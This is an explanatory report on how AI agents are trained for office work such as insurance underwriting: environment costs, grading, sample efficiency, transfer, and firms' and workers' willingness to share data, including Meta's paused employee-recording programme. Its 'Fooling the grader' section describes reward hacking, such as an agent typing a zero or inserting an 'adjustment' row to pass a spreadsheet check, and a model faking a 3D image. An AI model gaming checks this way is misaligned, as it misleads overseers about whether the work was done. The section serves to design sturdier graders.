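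Suppliers can connect several copied programs to make the work more realistic. Kourabi and Patel give the example of a message requesting a new feature halfway through a programming task. An underwriting environment could include a simulated broker, probably a language model following a script, to answer questions. The simulated broker would be cheap to run and could run without breaks. But it would be evasive only in ways the scriptwriter thought of, so an agent that learns to handle it may still be misled by a real broker.

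Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A Project Mercury model that took ten hours would cost $1,500 in pay, within the usual range. Copying a simple website to serve as the environment costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack.

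These prices make more sense per task. If an environment costs $F$ and supports $n$ tasks, each priced at $v$, and training on a task uses computing worth $g$, the cost per task is

$$c = \frac{F}{n} + v + g$$

Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates $g$ at about $2,400. With 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the total cost per task is $4,400 using the $300,000 product and about $3,470 using the $20,000 website. The expensive copy costs 15 times as much but raises the total by only about a quarter. Barber and Denain similarly note that a cheap, bad task may waste more money on computing than it saves.

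Two founders say exclusive rights to a practice environment cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. The higher price matters to an insurer that wants tasks built around its own practices and kept from competitors. But a developer can reuse the environment for its next model and keep records of the agent's successful attempts as demonstrations.

Newer figures for spending are less reliable. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects AI developers' spending to grow three to five times into 2026. *The data industry is still immature* repeats reports that Anthropic and OpenAI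 pay more than $1 million for a single environment and hundreds of millions a year in total. That total would be consistent with Wing's growth estimate, but the reports are second-hand, and a "single environment" may mean anything from one copied program to a whole simulated company. Until better price data appear, a forecaster could assume $300,000 for a copy of an insurer's rating system and also test $1 million.

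### Fooling the grader

Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, becomes more common with training if the grader rewards it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently treated resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of an environment's quality.

Suppose a broker's list of 40 buildings adds up to £2 million more than the total on the application form. The agent has to find out why and correct the spreadsheet, and the grader checks that the cell labelled "difference" now contains zero. The agent is supposed to discover that somebody entered one building twice, but it would also get full marks for just typing a zero into the cell.

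The developer might respond by making the grader change one building's value and check that the cell changes too. This catches the typed zero but not an agent that adds a row called "adjustment" for minus £2 million, because all the formulas still work. So the next version has to compare the rows with the broker's original list. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for such tricks takes "many many iterations".

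A language model grading work can be easier to fool than a person if it looks only at the finished product. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 faked. Catching the fake required opening the project file and inspecting its shapes, which an AI judge won't do if it can't reliably operate the software. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that the automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. That gap is small on average, but training pushes an agent toward the cases where the grader is wrong.

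### Tasks that teach nothing

A model trained with GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, learns nothing from a task that every attempt fails, or from one that every attempt passes. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, eight attempts produce a mixture of successes and failures only about 15% of the time, while 64 attempts do so about 73% of the time. This fits with Barber and Denain hearing that developers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that nobody has solved may also be impossible, so a second expert should try it without seeing the answer. Developers may drop a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time.

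Rare successes have a strong effect. GRPO gives a pass the weight

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 7 when 2% of attempts pass and only about 0.65 when 70% do. This makes grading errors most harmful on the hardest tasks. If an agent truly succeeds 2% of the time and the grader also passes 2% of its failures by mistake, about half the attempts it rewards are wrong.

An agent learning the judgement that underwriters gain from cases may at first almost never price an unusual factory properly, and the grader may be least reliable on such cases because experts themselves disagree about them. Barber and Denain report that imitation is more practical when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build, which is true of much of an underwriter's judgement.

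### Why quality control sets the pace

Developers can hire more task-writers quickly, but the number of good tasks does not grow in proportion. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may have a language model write their tasks, in which case the developer pays an expert's rate for work its own model could have done. A researcher at one AI developer complained that many copied websites were hastily generated and full of bugs.

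The effect on a schedule is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer wants $N$ tasks, each taking $a$ hours to write and $b$ hours to review, including repairs. Its writers can supply $W$ hours a week between them and its reviewers $R$. If the two groups work in parallel, the batch takes about

$$T = \max\left(\frac{Na}{W},\ \frac{Nb}{R}\right)$$

In an invented example, a developer needs 500 tasks, each of which takes ten hours to write and three to review. Forty part-time writers working ten hours a week each would finish in 12.5 weeks, but two reviewers working 30 hours a week each would need 25. Because reviewing takes longer, two more reviewers would halve the total time, while 40 more writers would not shorten it. A developer can replace these numbers with real ones after a pilot of 20 or 30 tasks.

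Good reviewers are hard to find because they need to understand underwriting well enough to see that a task is unrealistic, and language models well enough to see how an agent might cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that subject expertise and skill at instructing models mattered more for writing tasks than a background in machine learning. An insurer's senior underwriters have only the underwriting expertise, and they have the least time to spare.

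### Mechanize's argument about expertise

Mechanize's founders argue in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) that experts' "tacit knowledge, skills, and experience are now the bottleneck" in AI progress. In their account, early models improved by training on simple material from low-paid workers, who labelled pictures or wrote short answers. Models have since mastered the basics but struggle with long, open-ended work. The founders argue that teaching models this work requires people who have done it.

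They conclude that developers should build interactive software instead of fixed collections of examples, and should employ full-time specialists for months instead of contractors for a few hours. Their example is an engineer who maintains a company's computer systems. A simple test can show that a system works today, but not whether it will survive a failure, resist an attack or cope with ten times the traffic, all of which an experienced engineer considers. Somebody has to build those situations into the environment and reward the agent for handling them.

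Mechanize sells environments, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, so its founders have an interest in making the work sound scarce and difficult. The essay does not compare full-time specialists with contractors. Foody describes 100 people finding new failures once the tasks got longer, which suggests that contractors can still be useful, though he has the opposite commercial interest.

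Barber and Denain's interviews support part of the argument. If experts are easy to find but good tasks are still scarce, the bottleneck is turning what experts know into tasks and graders, which Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge "is no easy task". Their preference for sustained work makes more sense for some parts of a job than for others. Forty part-time underwriters could probably write good exercises on checking a submission. An exercise on handling a difficult account over a year, with its renewals, disputes and changes of broker, needs someone who can design the whole sequence. Piore's doubts about cutting jobs into separate tasks apply most strongly to this kind of work.

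### Matching the method to the know-how

Recordings and past files are better sources of knowledge specific to one firm, since contractors hired on the open market lack it and those who once worked there may not be free to share it. Foody similarly distinguishes between knowing how people do a task and knowing how a specific company does it, and says that an agent without both fails in real use. His company, Mercor, sells help with both and so stands to gain from this claim, but the outsourcing record also suggests it is right.

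Written rules require the least data collection, because the agent can read the manual while it works. For judgement learned from cases, a developer would do best to start with recordings of people working on difficult files, then have several experts compare the agent's attempts, and build practice tasks only where those experts agree well enough to define a grader.

| Kind of know-how | Recordings and past files | Paid experts | Practice environments |
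|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Show which rules people actually follow | Seldom worth the price | Good, because graders can check rules exactly |
| Sayable rules | Show that a rule exists, but not the reason for it | Best source, through rubrics and reviewers' corrections | Good once an expert has stated the rule |
| Judgement from cases | Best source of real examples, though rare cases arrive slowly | Useful for comparing answers, weaker for explaining them | Useful only with a reliable grader and some early successes |
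| Local knowledge | Best source, if the firm agrees and cleaning doesn't remove it | Poor, unless the experts work at the firm | Poor, unless the firm helps to build the environment |
| **Typical cost** | Mostly cleaning and checking | About $100 to $400 an hour in advertised pay | $200 to $2,000 a task, plus $20,000 to $300,000 for the copied program |
| **What limits speed** | Permission, and waiting for unusual cases | Reviewers' time | Reviewers' time, and repairs to graders |

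## How many examples an AI agent needs to learn a job

The number of examples an agent needs affects a forecast more than the price of each one. It depends mainly on two quantities. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and transfer is the extent to which learning one task or job improves performance on another. Suppose an agent needs $N$ examples of some kind of case, and what it has learned elsewhere saves it a share $s$ of them. If a developer records $n$ workers who each meet such a case $\lambda$ times a year, collecting enough examples takes about

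$$T = \frac{N(1-s)}{n\lambda} \text{ years}$$

If 40 underwriters each see an unusual factory once a month and nothing transfers, an agent that needs 2,000 examples has to wait more than four years for them, while one that needs 20 waits about two weeks. Nobody has published $N$ or $s$ for underwriting, so a forecaster has to estimate them from other work.

### What a model picked up from support workers

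Customer support provides good evidence that a model can learn unspoken skills from the records of a whole workforce. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied about 3 million text chats by 5,172 support workers for a large American software company. An AI firm had fine-tuned a GPT model on past chats. The firm labelled these chats with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and flagged those by workers whom the company considered top performers. For example, the best workers often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, and a model can learn this habit from the chats without anyone describing it.

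The tool suggested replies during live chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Because the company gave people access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, the economists could compare workers who had the tool with colleagues who were still waiting. They estimated

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of problems worker $i$ solved per hour in month $t$, $AI_{it}$ is 1 if the worker had the tool, and the other terms allow for the month, the worker and the worker's experience. The effect, $\beta$, was a 15% increase on average and about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

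This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned the top performers' habits and passed them on to novices. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the highly skilled ones. But some of the help came from links to the company's technical documents, which are explicit knowledge. A person also still chose every reply, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done the job alone. The model offered no suggestion in situations where it had too little training data.

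The tool helped most with relatively rare problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers already handled the common ones well. Pooling many workers' chats probably helps too, since a problem that one worker rarely sees may come up often across the workforce. A problem that occurs once in 10,000 chats would appear about 300 times in 3 million, but the average worker in the study handled only about 580 chats. An underwriting agent could benefit in the same way, although an underwriting file leaves out more of the work than a support chat, which records nearly everything the worker does.

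The study also gives a reason to record experts before they start using AI. Top workers followed the AI's suggestions more and more, even though this made their chats slightly worse. The economists worry that later models will have fewer original solutions to learn from as a result. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI can disrupt the best workers' routines.

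### Bridgewater's investors

The investment firm Bridgewater tried to teach a model to judge which documents deserve an investor's attention. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Bridgewater staff wrote for Thinking Machines, a company that sells training tools, describes six tasks. In one, the model decides whether a news story matters to a senior investor, and in another, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading. General models were right about half the time when the prompt only stated the task. A model fine-tuned on experts' judgements was right 84.7% of the time.

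The Straits Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) gives only those two results and says that better prompts didn't work. In the original account, however, instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best general model reached 78.2%. The experts could explain, for instance, that a small company's stock-market flotation is financial news but too minor for an investor who follows whole economies. Their written instructions therefore closed about 25 of the 35 percentage points between the bare prompt and the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning then removed about 30% of the errors that the best general model still made.

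Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong, so models trained on them did poorly. It then ran a trained model on its own training examples and sent experts only the cases where the model's answer differed from the label. An insurer could save its senior underwriters' time in the same way. But the method will miss errors that the labellers make consistently, because the model learns to make them too.

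The training method mattered about as much as the labels. Qwen3-235B, an open model, began at 44.8% and reached 73.5% with ordinary GRPO. Several changes to the training raised its score to 84.7%. Without one of those changes, alternating between batches from different tasks, the final model scored only 72.2%. A developer whose agent stops improving may need a better training method rather than more recordings.

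All six are short reading tasks that Thinking Machines calls trivial for investors, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would carry a case from submission to quote. Stronger general models have also come out since Bridgewater ran the comparison, in which GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate.

### A few thousand examples for one judgement

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned models on between 2,094 and 5,593 examples per field to judge research ideas, a skill academics use constantly but struggle to explain. Each example was a published article reduced to a short pitch containing the question and the theory, with no methods, results or names. The models had to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article, so guessing would be right 25%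 of the time. The best model scored 55.0% in public administration, 85.5% in psychology and between those two scores in six other fields.

In management research, the best model scored 59.2% after training on 4,479 pitches. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties, and 11 leading general models averaged 31.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the editors, since the model had trained on thousands of labelled answers and they hadn't. A journal's rank is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. But an insurer would give an agent a task much like this one, reproducing the decisions of an institution whose members can't fully explain them.

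General models did badly even with written criteria. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in which the model reasoned in words before answering, and it reached only 40.3%. They take this as a sign that the judgement is tacit. They may be right, but they tested only one such set-up in one field, and reinforcement learning worked well at Bridgewater.

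The fine-tuned models tended to be right more often when they were more confident. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, they averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. An underwriting agent with the same ability could decide the files where its confidence is high and hand off the rest, though an insurer would have to check that its confidence is also reliable on unusual submissions.

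A reasonable starting value for $N$ is thus 2,000 to 6,000 examples for one narrow judgement. The Agent-R² researchers used a similar number, about 3,000 demonstrations, for office documents. This gets a model well above chance, which may still be far below what an insurer would accept. Suppose an agent makes errors on 40% of cases after 2,000 examples, and each doubling of the examples cuts errors by a fifth. (Both numbers are invented.) The number of doublings needed to reach 10% is

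$$\frac{\ln(0.10/0.40)}{\ln(0.8)} \approx 6.2$$

which means about 150,000 examples. An insurer can find its own rate by training on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 old files and comparing the errors. It should expect the curve to flatten where underwriters disagree with one another.

The number of examples is separate from the number of attempts an agent makes at each task. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that reinforcement learning takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. A post on Redwood Research's blog gives a guess of 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task, costing $0.10 to $1 each, and a reader replied that 10,000 was more likely. The number of attempts affects the computing budget more than the schedule, because attempts don't use up experts' time once the grader works.

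### Whether training in one field helps in another

Gong and colleagues tested their management models on the other seven fields without further training. The smallest averaged 32.4% and the largest, GPT-4.1, averaged 37.9%. One way to express this is as the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the move:

$$\tau = \frac{a_{\text{new}} - 25}{a_{\text{home}} - 25}$$

where both accuracies are percentages. GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% at home, so it kept about 43%, while the smallest model kept about 22%. Larger models may therefore carry more across, though four models are not many to judge by.

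Time had a smaller effect. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from 2025 and later, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The older model kept about 65% of the newer one's above-chance accuracy, equivalent to losing about 8% a year for five years. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to rising standards because the older model awarded the top tier about 50% too often. Some of the drop may be due to the older model's smaller training set of 3,368 pitches, compared with 4,479 for the newer one.

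Reinforcement learning can make an agent worse at work it hasn't practised. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In early runs, the model's scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as it improved in the one it was practising.

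The realism of the training environment didn't determine whether the model kept its other skills. Household and laboratory tasks are similar, yet the model did better at laboratory work after training on the puzzle game Sokoban than after training on household tasks. The environments that preserved other skills tended to require sorting through a lot of information or making long plans. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, it performed better in other environments. A practice inbox for an underwriting agent should therefore probably contain newsletters and meeting invitations as well as submissions.

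Demonstrations had mixed effects. The model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, even after long reinforcement learning, until the researchers fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations. This initial fine-tuning also helped the model keep its skills in the environments the demonstrations covered, but made it more likely to lose skills in other environments. Developers of leading models train on many environments at once, so their models may forget less than an experiment with a small model and one environment suggests.

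Other work also finds that training in one area brings limited gains in others. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained only on mathematics kept more of their other abilities after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, but did not improve much outside mathematics. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) links transfer to how often a subject appeared in the text a model first learned from. Training in other areas improved models very little in subjects that seldom appeared, such as abstract logic. If that holds for insurance, training an agent in property cover might help it with liability cover, because people have written a great deal about both, but would not help it with one insurer's private opinion of its brokers.

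None of these experiments measures $s$, because they report accuracy rather than examples saved. A developer could measure it by training two agents on liability cases, one that has already learned property insurance and one that hasn't, and counting how many cases each needs to reach the same accuracy. Until somebody does this, a cautious forecaster would set $s$ at zero for local knowledge and not much higher for other knowledge.

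### Learning during the work

A new underwriter learns some of her job after she starts. If an agent could also learn steadily from corrections, which researchers call continual learning, the developer would need only enough examples to make it useful at first. It could then pick up local knowledge on the job.

Agents that keep notes and reread files already do some of this. The two experiments on expert judgement roughly show how much instructions alone can improve a model. Instructions added about 25 percentage points in Bridgewater's experiment, while general models given written criteria were not far above chance at judging research ideas. Instructions probably helped more at Bridgewater because the investors could state much of what they wanted. Neither experiment tested an agent that had built up months of notes. An insurer could test this by giving an agent 200 past corrections and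 checking whether it stops repeating the mistakes.

People who know the technology well disagree about how soon agents will learn as people do. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. One weakness of learning from context is that it doesn't work over as long a period as human learning does, according to a footnote in the newsletter version of Forethought's September 2026 essay.

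Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if an agent that learns like a person were close, it would be pointless for developers to pay suppliers for environments that teach models one skill at a time. Their spending is some evidence that they don't expect such an agent soon, but they might buy the same environments even if it were two years away, because the skills would earn money in the meantime.

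Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that an agent must keep updating what it knows because the world is much more complicated than any simulator. They have started a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. Their argument seems right about insurance, where brokers and risks keep changing, but it doesn't show that their method will work.

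### Davidson's case for a few months

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take a huge amount of data. But he expects AI to automate AI research, and the automated researchers to invent methods that learn from as few examples as people do. He thinks those methods will work on ordinary jobs, so a few months of recordings would be enough.

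The case begins with AI systems that improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes one of the strongest objections, that research depends on experiments, which need computing power. A more awkward objection, from a reader of Davidson's newsletter, is that frontier researchers need good judgement about methods hardly anyone has used, so AI may need to learn efficiently before it can lead the research meant to make it do so.

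Davidson partly concedes this. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, but no such literature exists for a method that AI invented last week. He thinks this will slow progress without stopping it, since AI can write many practice examples itself. He also says that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, which would delay everything that follows. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, is more certain. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by Transformer, he says that the need for data will definitely slow things down.

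Davidson's next premise is that this research will produce learners at least as efficient as people. The gap is enormous. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words or pieces of words. The ratio is somewhere between 50,000 and a million or so. Making models bigger can't close it. DeepMind's Chinchilla study described a model's prediction error as

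$$L = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the model's size, $D$ is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. For a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same error with less text, by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

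using the study's values of roughly 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$. Dwarkesh Patel puts this factor at about 10.

This calculation doesn't refute Davidson, because he is relying on new methods: better training algorithms, better learning from context, practice data written by AI, and entirely new approaches. The human brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone will achieve it soon. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will become that efficient, because it is unclear how much its efficiency has improved so far. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that much of the apparent progress came from better data.

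Davidson has better evidence for his claim that learning methods transfer even where trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a single training method, produced networks that mastered both games. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. The transfer experiments with Sokoban and journal articles tested trained models, so they don't count against this claim.

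Reed asks how researchers in a data centre would know that a new method works on real jobs. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Davidson would develop methods on some digital tasks and check them on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software, along with a few real jobs. That seems a good approach for office work where someone can check the result the same week, but it is weaker for underwriting, where a bad decision may not show for years.

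Even an AI that learns efficiently may still need more than a few months of recordings, because jobs vary so much. The economist David Hugh-Jones (2025), in *Training AI will take longer than you think*, expects AI to take over occupations "one by one". He asks whether a lawyer's tacit skills would help a doctor, or whether a town planner's in Leeds would help one in Bristol. People specialise for years, and even a very clever person who changes jobs has a lot to learn. He therefore distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person.

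The experiments so far mostly support Hugh-Jones's view on transfer. But a developer with enough money can collect examples for 100 occupations at once, so his view implies a separate cost for each occupation more than a long delay. Dwarkesh Patel adds that a developer can afford to train very inefficiently for common tasks, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. That would apply to ordinary property insurance, but perhaps not to a specialist line that only three insurers offer.

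Reed also objects that the data doesn't exist for most tasks, so even a more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. Davidson's recordings would create some of that data, if employers agree to them.

### What 1,000 recordings would contain

The 1,000 people in Davidson's estimate, each recording four months of work, would supply

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 333 \text{ person-years}$$

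which he rounds down to 300. An event that a worker meets once in ten years would appear about 33 times. The table compares this with a single insurer that records 40 underwriters, assuming that cases arrive evenly through the year and nothing transfers.

| How often one underwriter meets the case | Examples from 1,000 people in four months | Examples from 40 people in four months | Time for 40 people to supply 2,000 |
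|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times a year | About 16,700 | About 670 | 1 year |
| Once a month | 4,000 | 160 | About 4 years |
| Once a year | About 330 | About 13 | 50 years |
| Once in ten years | About 33 | About 1 | 500 years |

With present methods, even 1,000 people would supply enough examples only of fairly common cases. If agents learned as efficiently as people, 33 examples might be plenty. The single insurer would still have a problem, because the chance of recording no example at all of a once-in-ten-years case is

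$$e^{-40 \times (4/12) \times 0.1} \approx 26\%$$

Know-how specific to one role is even harder to learn. Davidson says the agent would have to shadow the one person who does the job, and four months of shadowing gives a third of a person-year of examples.

The averages also don't account for tasks tied to fixed dates, such as January renewals. A four-month window has only a one-in-three chance of including a task that falls in the same month every year. Recording 333 people for a full year would yield the same number of person-years and include every annual task, but it would take eight months longer. Rare events can also cluster. After a major flood, hundreds of underwriters may see the same unusual kind of submission within weeks, and then none for a decade. The recordings would contain either a great many examples, all from one flood, or none.

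Some decisions have results that appear too late for any recording to capture. If an underwriter insures a manufacturer against injury claims, the claims may arrive years after she quotes the policy. Four months of recordings would show what she decided but not whether she was right. Only old files contain those outcomes, and the older a file is, the more likely she would now decide the case differently.

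## Getting firms and workers to share what they know

Insurers own the old files, and the recordings would have to show their staff at work, so a developer needs permission to use either. Better training methods may reduce the number of firms that have to agree, but the developer still has to wait for their answers.

### Why an insurer might refuse

Suppose an insurer has spent 30 years learning which small manufacturers are safer than they look. If it lets a developer train a shared model on its files, its rivals can soon use an agent with the same knowledge built in. In the Forethought essay, Davidson says that firms' strong default today is to refuse for this reason. He adds that developers win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

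One of his answers is for the developer to pay the insurer more than the insurer's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. The developer could afford this because a shared model could earn far more across the economy than the insurer could earn by keeping its knowledge to itself. If sharing cost the insurer $20 million a year, for example, a developer selling agents to 100 insurers would need an extra $200,000 a year from each to cover it, which doesn't sound impossible.

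Davidson concedes that executives might still refuse because they want to run their own business, or might hold out for a larger share. He also says the gain from combining a firm's data with AI is much smaller today than it would be after the burst of automated research he expects. A forecaster who assumes present methods therefore shouldn't count on very high offers. Similar insurers' files overlap, so the next set is worth less once a developer has bought from two or three, and an insurer that holds out too long may find that nobody needs its files.

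Davidson has more confidence in exclusive deals. The developer fine-tunes a model on one insurer's data, and the resulting agent works only for that insurer, so the insurer keeps its advantage over rivals. He lists several ways this could fail: the insurer may not trust the developer to keep its word, employees may fight their own replacement, and companies are often slow to adopt anything new. An insurer could reduce the trust problem by fine-tuning an open model on its own computers, but it would need staff who know how to train models, and the agent would still learn the job at only one insurer.

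Davidson expects resistance in competitive industries to break down once one company has adopted AI. Insurers would feel some of that competitive pressure quickly, because a rival that answers brokers within minutes will win business. But it takes years of claims to show that an agent's judgement is sound, so cautious insurers would have a defensible reason to wait.

### Deals so far

Bridgewater's fine-tuned model resembles Davidson's exclusive arrangement, since the firm used its own experts and data to build it for its own investors. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, discusses the model alongside Ford in her article for The Straits Times. Ford rehired veteran engineers to train its automated quality systems, which weren't working well enough, although many people took the rehiring as a victory for humans over machines.

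The law firm Freshfields made a deal with Anthropic to build specialist legal tools for possible later sale to rival firms, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Freshfields presumably expects to gain more from going first than it will lose if competitors get the tools. Still, a firm can help design a product without letting anyone train on its clients' files, so the deal is weak evidence that law firms will sell their records.

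Outright sales seem easiest when the seller has no business left to protect. Buyers have acquired failed startups for their code, but OpenAI gave up on other records from closed companies because they contained personal information. A defunct insurer wouldn't worry about rivals, but its files would become more outdated every month.

### After the insurer says yes

Even a willing insurer may not be able to hand over usable files. The broker's submission might be in a document store, the price in the rating software and the argument about the price in somebody's email. If the insurer once bought a competitor, it may have two of each system. One may file a case under its policy number and another under the customer's name, which brokers spell in several ways.

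Somebody has to match all this up, and software can do only part of the job. A blank site inspection date might mean that nobody inspected the building or that the inspector filed the report elsewhere. A language model can find every blank in an afternoon, but it can't tell from the blanks alone what they mean, so the developer has to take someone who was there away from other work to ask.

Several departments also have to agree. The security team decides what information may leave the company, lawyers review the contracts with brokers, and the claims department may not want outsiders examining its mistakes. Managers who fear that the project will make their team look slow or unnecessary can delay it for months without refusing. For similar reasons, large companies often take a year or more to set up ordinary business software.

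Asking everyone at once helps a good deal. Suppose $n$ departments each take $m$ weeks on average to approve, and their answers follow an exponential distribution, in which most come fairly soon and a few take very long. The expected wait for the slowest is

$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If five departments each take an average of four weeks to decide, approaching them all at once takes about nine weeks, compared with 20 if the developer approaches them one after another. This doesn't make refusals less likely. If each department has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the rest, all five agree only 59% of the time.

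### Meta's recording of its own staff

Meta planned to record its own employees, so it did not need another company's permission. Reuters reported the plan on 21 April 2026, and Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) summarises it. Software called the Model Capability Initiative would record US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work apps and websites, and take periodic screenshots for context. Meta told staff in a memo that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work".

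Meta told Platformer that agents meant to use computers need real examples of people using them, such as clicking buttons and choosing from menus. These skills are far more basic than an underwriter's judgement. But Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Gmail was among the approved applications, so he suggested that anyone with concerns might avoid checking personal email on a work computer. Meta said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews and had safeguards for sensitive content. The same week, it announced it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave another 6,000 positions unfilled.

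Meta staff worried that the tracking software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and some feared they were training their replacements. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against it. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and described in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). The petition's supporters still wanted Meta to scrap the tracking entirely.

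On 18 June Meta found that more employees could open some of the recordings than it had intended, and four days later it paused the programme, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. The exposed material included private conversations. Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

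As of 11 September, the recording was still suspended, the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned. The company hasn't said whether it trained any model on the data it collected.

The recording therefore lasted about two months, and the suspension had already lasted longer than that. The petition probably didn't cause the suspension, since before the leak it had won only half-hour pauses and the chance to request an exemption. Little more than 2% of Meta's workforce of about 80,000 signed it, though the share must have been higher among the US staff whom Meta recorded. A forecaster should treat a security failure as a separate cause of delay, which can stop a project even when most employees have put up with it.

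### How much workers hold back

Employees can accept recording software on their laptops and still withhold their best ideas. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested whether people become less forthcoming when they learn what recordings are for. They recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through the paid-survey website Prolific. Each person watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen half, the video also explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of employees.

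The researchers then asked about five kinds of sharing, including recorded demonstrations, written documentation and extra monitoring. The average share of people who were unwilling was 35% higher in relative terms among those who had seen the explanation, so if 20% would have refused without it, 27% would refuse after seeing it. Only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Those who had seen the explanation also said they would be more inclined to slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that effect could have been due to chance.

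These results cover only what people say they would do for an employer. The researchers also asked about work that participants really did: how much they would charge to take a 100-minute survey to help build an AI that answers surveys. Those who had seen the explanation asked for about $13 more, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. The difference shrank to about $4 when the researchers reminded participants that they might lose the work to someone cheaper.

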